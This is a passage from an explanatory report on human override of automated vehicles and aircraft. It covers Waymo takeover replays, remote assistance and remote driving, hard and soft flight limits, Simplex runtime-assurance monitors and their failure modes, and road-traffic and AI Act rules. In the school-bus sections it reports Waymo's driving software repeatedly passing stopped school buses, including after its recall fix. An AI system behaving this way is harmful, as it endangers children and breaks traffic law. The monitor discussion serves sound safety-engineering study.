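| 1 s | The car behind hits the Waymo at 6 m/s |

A difference of a quarter of a second in the model can change whether the operator is judged to have prevented a crash or interrupted a safe stop. For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues used models that produce a single response to each situation. Running the replay many times with different delays would give a probability instead, which would reflect the uncertainty better but be harder to turn into a count.

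The sensor data can mislead too. If the operator swerved into another lane, the sensors recorded the scene from that lane, but the simulated car stayed in the original one. The further the two paths diverge, the more of the view the simulator has to generate without recorded data. This is one reason to trust a replay for only a few seconds.

The answer also depends on the software version. Schwall and colleagues used the version running at the time of each takeover. A newer version might have produced fewer contacts, but Waymo had improved it partly by studying those same takeovers, so the test would have been too easy.

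Simulation remains central to how Waymo develops its cars. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a secondary account, describes a framework the company announced in December 2025, in which a driver, a simulator and a critic all rely on one AI model. Sharing a model may make the simulator more realistic, but an error in the model could affect all three. If the model wrongly predicts that cyclists will always give way, the driver may pull out in front of one, the simulated cyclist may give way, and the critic may not flag the mistake.

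An outside investigator cannot easily check for this, because the company owns the driving software, the logs and the models of other road users. The company also has an interest in the result, because a replay in which the software would have coped makes the product look better and the human supervisor look unnecessary. An independent laboratory could run the replay instead, but only if the company handed over the raw sensor data and the software version from the day of the event.

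### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. A vehicle equipped with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

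An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same. Nobody was hurt.

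In most of the failed interventions described so far, people had too little time. Here the car was stationary and could have waited until the bus left. The person had to answer one question about what was visible and got it wrong. The NTSB has not explained why. Distance from the scene cannot fully explain such errors, since four drivers who were there had already passed the bus.

Those four drivers also made the Waymo's correct stop look odd, because other traffic was flowing past it. When it then drove on, it was doing what everyone else was doing. A person judging the car by how normal it looked would have worried while it was stopped and missed the mistake it made by driving on.

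The answer was a harmful override only if the car would otherwise have waited. A replay might show whether it would have, but it is unwise to assume so given the software's record around school buses.

The car could also have treated the answer with more suspicion. Suppose that its software put the chance of active signals at 70%, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance of active signals is still

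0.7 × 0.05 ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = about 11%

Waiting is then the better choice if passing a loading bus is more than about eight times as bad as waiting needlessly. Almost everyone would put the ratio higher than that. Under these invented figures, one person's answer should not be enough to send the car past the bus, though it might justify asking a second person.

### Violations without a remote worker's mistake

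Waymo's software had been passing school buses for months before the Austin case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped beside a bus, then steered around its front, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

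The violations continued. According to Shepardson, Austin's school district said five occurred in November after an earlier software update, and that Waymo had refused its request to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA said most of the incidents came after Waymo declared the fix complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, although a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation.

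The software, acting without bad advice, accounts for more of the documented violations than remote workers do. Of the cases here, only the January one includes a recorded wrong answer from a person. These cases do not show whether the software or the remote workers recognise school buses more reliably, because Waymo has not published how often remote workers answer such questions or how often they are right.

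It is also unclear how the cars compare with human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse at this task. Counts depend heavily on how violations are detected, since Austin's buses carry cameras that record them, while reports from Atlanta rely on witnesses.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's cars had driven their earlier miles on different software, so those miles could not be used to predict the violations. The recall notice supports this reading, since the release that introduced the fault came a month after Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July. A supervisor who had watched the cars that summer would have had an equally outdated idea of what to expect.

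### Remote assistance

In *remote assistance*, people at a distance respond to a driverless vehicle's requests for information or give it guidance, while the software does the driving. In *remote driving*, a person at a distance steers, brakes and accelerates.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American companies to ask about their remote workers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, gives their answers. The report comes from one senator's staff, not a Senate committee, and argues for tighter regulation, but it contains figures the companies had not volunteered before.

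All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers step in. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate for remote assistance.

Some companies did report *latency*, the delay in sending information between car and worker. Average one-way latency ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Waymo reported 0.15 seconds for its American workers and 0.25 for those abroad, and May Mobility's worst case was 0.5 seconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for an answer, and it is unlikely to explain the mistake in Austin.

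Staffing may matter more. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines, and Waymo required those workers to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Nobody can continuously watch that many cars, so the software has to detect a problem and request help. Remote assistance therefore offers little protection against errors the software does not detect.

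Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said that its system can reject a suggestion, but Markey's office points out that the car in Austin did not. The assurance is more convincing when the sensors can check the advice, as when a worker tells a car to drive forward and there is a wall ahead. But when a car requests help because its software cannot tell with confidence whether a bus's signals are active, the software has little basis for rejecting the answer.

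### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla told Markey that its remote workers can drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that happened while remote workers were driving.

| Date | Why the remote worker took over | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The software would not move forward | A metal fence, at 8 mph, after mounting the curb |
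| January 2026 | The safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade, at 9 mph |
| May 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump, at 2 mph |

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the count had reached five by November 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the remote worker took control. Two of the reports did not mark a remote driver in the form's field for one, so a search of that field alone would miss them.

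Electrek says that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but successful interventions would not appear in such reports. The five crashes could therefore reflect a high or a very low failure rate.

In the cases where the car had already stopped, leaving it there would have avoided the collision. But a stranded car can block a road, and its passengers need to get out safely, so somebody has to move it eventually. Remote driving should therefore be compared with other ways of recovering the car, such as sending a driver to it. A remote driver works from a delayed picture and cannot feel the car mount a curb or start down a slope. At 10 mph, a picture that is 0.3 seconds old shows the car 1.3 m behind its true position.

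Motorhead found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. This is weak evidence that their cars are safer to recover, because Waymo says it does not use remote driving, with one exception. A trained worker can move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that nobody had ever used this function outside training.

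## Deciding who has the last word

Waymo says its software can reject a remote worker's suggestion, so the software has the last word in some disagreements. Every designer of an automated vehicle has to decide which ones, and aircraft manufacturers have made different choices.

### Hard limits, soft limits and shared control

An Airbus A320 in normal operation will not bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. These are *hard limits*. A Boeing 777 has *soft limits*, which means the control wheel pushes back if the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder. Under *shared control*, the person and the machine act on the same controls at once, as when a car nudges the steering wheel while the driver is holding it.

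| Design | What happens in a disagreement | Error it reduces | Error it increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The machine wins at the limit | Harmful overrides, such as a panicked pull that would stall the aircraft | Missed overrides when the limit, or the sensor behind it, is wrong |
| Soft limit | The person wins by pushing hard enough | Missed overrides, because the pilot can always get past a faulty limit | Harmful overrides by a startled person who pushes hard |
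| Shared control | The vehicle follows a mixture of both inputs | Harmful overrides that are small or brief | Missed overrides by a person who pushes too gently, and mixtures that neither side wanted |
| Safety monitor | A simple backup takes control at a limit | Harmful inputs from a person, or missed overrides of complex software | Needless interventions |

Lufthansa 1829 shows how a hard limit can be dangerous. With two sensors frozen, the A321's software nearly left the pilots with no stick position that would raise the nose. The Atlas Air crash shows the weakness of soft limits, which is that the force a pilot applies reflects how strongly the pilot disagrees but not whether the pilot is right. The first officer pushed with more than 25 pounds of force while he was wrong about what the aircraft was doing.

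Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew briefly pulled about 5 g to recover, which bent the aircraft, but they landed it in San Francisco. At the same speed, a pull-out at 2.5 g needs at least twice as much height. But the dive began when the aircraft rolled over after an engine lost power, and a hard limit on bank might well have prevented the roll. Accident rates cannot easily settle the argument, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways.

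Shared control avoids an abrupt handover. In a simple version,

steering = *w* × person's input + (1 − *w*) × machine's input

where *w* is the person's share of control. Small mistakes by either side partly cancel out, but two good plans can combine into a bad one. If the driver steers left round an obstacle, the machine steers right by the same amount and *w* is one half, the car drives straight into it.

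### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. In its accident report, the NTSB examined whether envelope protection had affected the touchdown.

The aircraft was flying slowly enough for the protection to be active during the last 150 feet. The captain pulled the stick back progressively and held it fully back for the final two seconds. Holding it there normally commands the highest angle of attack the software allows, 17.5 degrees, but the aircraft touched down at between 13 and 14 degrees. Airbus found in a simulation that the software had weakened the captain's nose-up inputs, even though about 3.5 degrees of margin remained. Investigation documents quoted in *Sully's Flare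 on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum, attribute the effect to a part of the software that damps slow swings in height and speed.

The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* says that the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose that softens a landing. The NTSB's more balanced account notes that the protection also let the captain pull the stick all the way back without risk of a stall. The board concluded that pilots would understand the aircraft better if their training covered how the protection weakens their inputs, and it asked the FAA to require such training.

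The lost margin may have made the impact harder. The aircraft was descending at 12.5 feet per second when it hit the water. If the extra angle had produced 15% more lift for one second, it would have slowed the descent by about 5 feet per second. But that is a generous estimate, and a softer touchdown was far from certain even with full control. In a simulator, pilots who knew the engines would fail met Airbus's touchdown targets in only one of 12 attempts.

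In this case the hard limit probably prevented a worse error than the one it caused. Without it, a full pull at that speed could have stalled the aircraft just above the river. The captain may not have known how slow he was, because the NTSB found that ground-proximity alerts had probably silenced the spoken low-speed warning.

### How a safety monitor works

To set the limits in an airliner, engineers must know how the aircraft responds to its controls. They can use the same knowledge to build a safety monitor that supervises a controller nobody fully understands, an approach called *runtime assurance*. Its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, combines a complex controller, a simple backup, and a monitor that switches between them.

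1. The complex controller proposes a command. This controller can be a neural network or a person.
2. The monitor predicts the vehicle's state one short step later if it carries out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from that state.
4. If it could, the vehicle carries out the command unchanged. If not, the backup takes control.
5. Once the vehicle is safely back within the limit, the monitor can return control to the complex controller.

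*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. In words,

command carried out = the proposed command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup's command

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 70 m from a stationary obstacle. The backup system brakes at 8 m/s², and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. A faulty controller keeps commanding the car to accelerate at 2 m/s².

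| Time | Distance to obstacle | Room left after stopping, if the car obeys for one more step | Monitor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 70 m | 10.0 m | Allow |
| 0.1 s | 67.0 m | 6.2 m | Allow |
| 0.2 s | 64.0 m | 2.4 m | Allow |
| 0.3 s | 60.9 m | −1.5 m | Brake |

The car stops 2.4 m short of the obstacle. The monitor needed only the current command and the physics of the car over the next tenth of a second, not the reason the controller commanded acceleration or what it would command next.

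In general, if the vehicle starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, the monitor allows only commands that leave it in such a state. Otherwise, the backup takes over while it can still keep the vehicle safe. The vehicle therefore stays safe whatever the complex controller does. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that, as a result, engineers have to certify only the monitor and the backup in advance. A human supervisor who judges a car by how odd its behaviour looks can't guarantee that it will stay safe.

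### Where safety monitors fail

The proof depends on accurate sensor readings. If the distance sensor in the example reads 10 m too high, the monitor does not intervene until 0.6 seconds, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. A bad reading can also trigger an unnecessary intervention. MCAS was a simple rule that acted on one sensor, though not a full Simplex design, and it became dangerous when that sensor gave a false reading.

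The backup can be unsafe too. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the same car would start braking at 0.3 seconds and still hit the obstacle at about 18 m/s. Hard braking may also cause a rear-end collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. Some engineers put most of their effort into verifying the backup, the monitor and the switching rule beforehand. Others don't assume that the backup is safe in general. Their system computes new escape paths as it runs, and it can always return to the last one it found to be safe.

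Designers can make the limits more cautious, but then the monitor interrupts more often. If they assume wet-road braking at all times, the monitor calculates that the car needs 90 m to stop from 30 m/s, and it will brake before a controller can carry out a safe lane change at 70 m. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a related tradeoff. Switching conditions that engineers work out in advance take little computation to check but can be too restrictive. Computing the proof while the vehicle is moving gives the complex controller more freedom, but a small onboard computer may not finish in time.

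A monitor also enforces only the limits its designers gave it. A monitor that only prevents collisions would have let a Waymo pass a stopped school bus, as long as no child was in the car's path.

Many cars on the road rely on a person to do the monitor's job. A Level 2 driver has to watch the complex controller, decide when it has become unsafe, and then act as the backup. Simplex depends on certifying the monitor and the backup beforehand, but nobody can certify that a particular driver will be looking at the road. In the Tempe crash, Uber had left emergency braking to the operator, and she was looking at her phone.

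### Garmin's emergency landing system

Garmin Autoland is a backup for the pilot of a small aircraft. It chooses an airport, flies there, tells air traffic control what it is doing, and lands. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. A pilot can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button.

Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, six years after Garmin introduced it. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had a cabin pressure problem on a flight from Aspen, Colorado. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* quotes the operator's chief executive as saying that Autoland activated by itself after the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. The aircraft landed safely at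 Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

Neither pilot was incapacitated, although the system's automatic messages reported otherwise. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the operator called this a "conservative judgment". The crew could therefore have cancelled the landing.

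Leaving Autoland on was sensible partly because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, so a pilot who feels well enough to take over may be mistaken. The event shows that Autoland works in a real emergency, but not that it saved anyone, because two conscious pilots with oxygen might have landed just as safely by hand. It also shows how a wrong guess about the crew can mislead other people. Controllers who believe that both pilots are unconscious will handle the flight differently, and a pilot who then cancels the landing could surprise everyone nearby.

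An off switch is less risky in Autoland than in an F-16 during an automatic pull-up. Autoland flies the plane for minutes, so a pilot who cancels it by mistake usually has time to restart it.

### What the rules require

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* describes competing readings of this duty in the Vienna Convention and its 1949 predecessor. On one reading, a driver must be a human who can steer, brake and accelerate, which would rule out some forms of automated driving.

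Two amendments have relaxed the duty. Since 2016, Article 8(5bis) has allowed driver-assistance systems that meet international technical rules, and other such systems if the driver can override them or switch them off. The convention therefore treats the override as a safeguard, without accounting for the harm it might do.

Since 2022, Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has treated the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and domestic law. The article, whose text appears in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), does not require an override. It has effect only within the country whose rules apply, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

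Regulation 157, on cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane, deals with harmful overrides much more directly. Its introduction promises that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules in United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) qualify that promise:

- A driver's steering overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration, which manufacturers must set so as to prevent accidental overrides. The threshold varies with whether the driver is attentive.
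- Braking harder than the system always overrides it, whereas pressing the accelerator may do so.
- During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching the system off until the risk of an imminent collision has passed.
- The car may reduce or suppress any driver input if it detects that the input itself is creating an imminent risk of collision.

The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. If a driver holds down the accelerator and closes on a lorry at 10 m/s, the risk becomes imminent when the gap falls to 10 m, one second before impact. The system's power to suppress the driver's input is therefore narrow. It is also optional, so a manufacturer can comply with a system that always obeys the driver.

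When the driver turns the system off, emergency braking must stay on, and the car must not switch automatically to another mode that keeps steering or controlling its speed. The second rule removes one cause of mode confusion. The original version of the regulation, which Lexploria reproduces, requires the car to record each time it reduces or suppresses a driver's input. Those records could help investigators establish whether suppression prevents more harm than it causes.

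A UN forum approved broader rules for automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The rules require such systems to drive at least as safely as a competent human. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, a car that relies on a person as its fallback must check that the person is ready before handing over control. Draft Regulation 185, one of the new rules, is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (30 July 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do.

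Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. As appropriate to the system, the people overseeing it must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. The article warns about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but not about wrongly rejecting good output. The safe-state requirement does address the danger of an abrupt stop.

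Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in road traffic management, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It is due to apply to AI in regulated products in 2028. Even then, it will not apply directly to cars or airliners, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. However, the EU must take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

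Of the rules in force or awaiting application, only Regulation 157 treats a driver's override as a possible cause of a crash and lets the system block it. None of them requires a manufacturer to show that allowing human override reduces harm overall.

### Reasons to keep human authority anyway

Suppose that careful measurement showed an override to cause slightly more harm than it prevented. There would still be arguments for keeping it.

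One reason to give people the last word is accountability, since it seems unfair to hold them responsible for a machine they cannot overrule. US aviation rules give the pilot in command both direct responsibility for the aircraft and final authority over it. But responsibility can move along with control. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, protects the person behind the wheel from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself.

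An override can also make accountability worse. A driver who has one second to correct a machine has little control but may still take most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure the way the front of a car absorbs an impact. The accountability argument therefore supports an override only where people have enough time and information to use it well.

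Consent is a different reason to give a person the last word. People accept risks for the sake of running their own lives, and someone may reasonably prefer a slightly more dangerous car that obeys them to a safer one that doesn't. This argument is strong for a person travelling alone in an empty place, but much weaker on a motorway or in an airliner, where most of the people at risk have no say in how the driver or pilot uses the override.

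People can also consent in advance to being overruled. The F-16 pilots who at first insisted on final authority later flew with a system that ignored some of their inputs during a pull-up. A driver might choose a car that prevents a startled jerk of the wheel from sending it into the next lane. That choice is better informed than one made during the emergency, if the manufacturer has explained what the car will not do.

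The argument from unforeseen failures is harder to answer because it is an objection to the measurement itself. Designers can count only the unsafe actions they know how to recognise. The crew on the first Lion Air flight stopped a system they had never heard of, and no test of known faults would have shown that they could.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the designers counted 50 unsafe actions in 10,000 for the better machine, and the override caused more harm than it prevented. The override would break even at about 83 unsafe actions, so the designers would have to have missed about 33 for every 50 they counted. That would be a big error for a system with years of service, but it is quite possible for one that has just had a software update. If people caught unfamiliar failures less often than familiar ones, the designers would have to have missed even more.

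Unforeseen failures are a good reason to keep a way to switch the machine off, but not to let every input cancel every manoeuvre. Designers can make the system ignore a reflexive push during the last second before impact and still provide a separate switch that works at all other times. Such a switch would have been enough for the Lion Air crew, who had several minutes to find the problem. People would still be exposed to a fault that first appears in that last second, but hardly anyone could recognise and correct one in time, even with full control.
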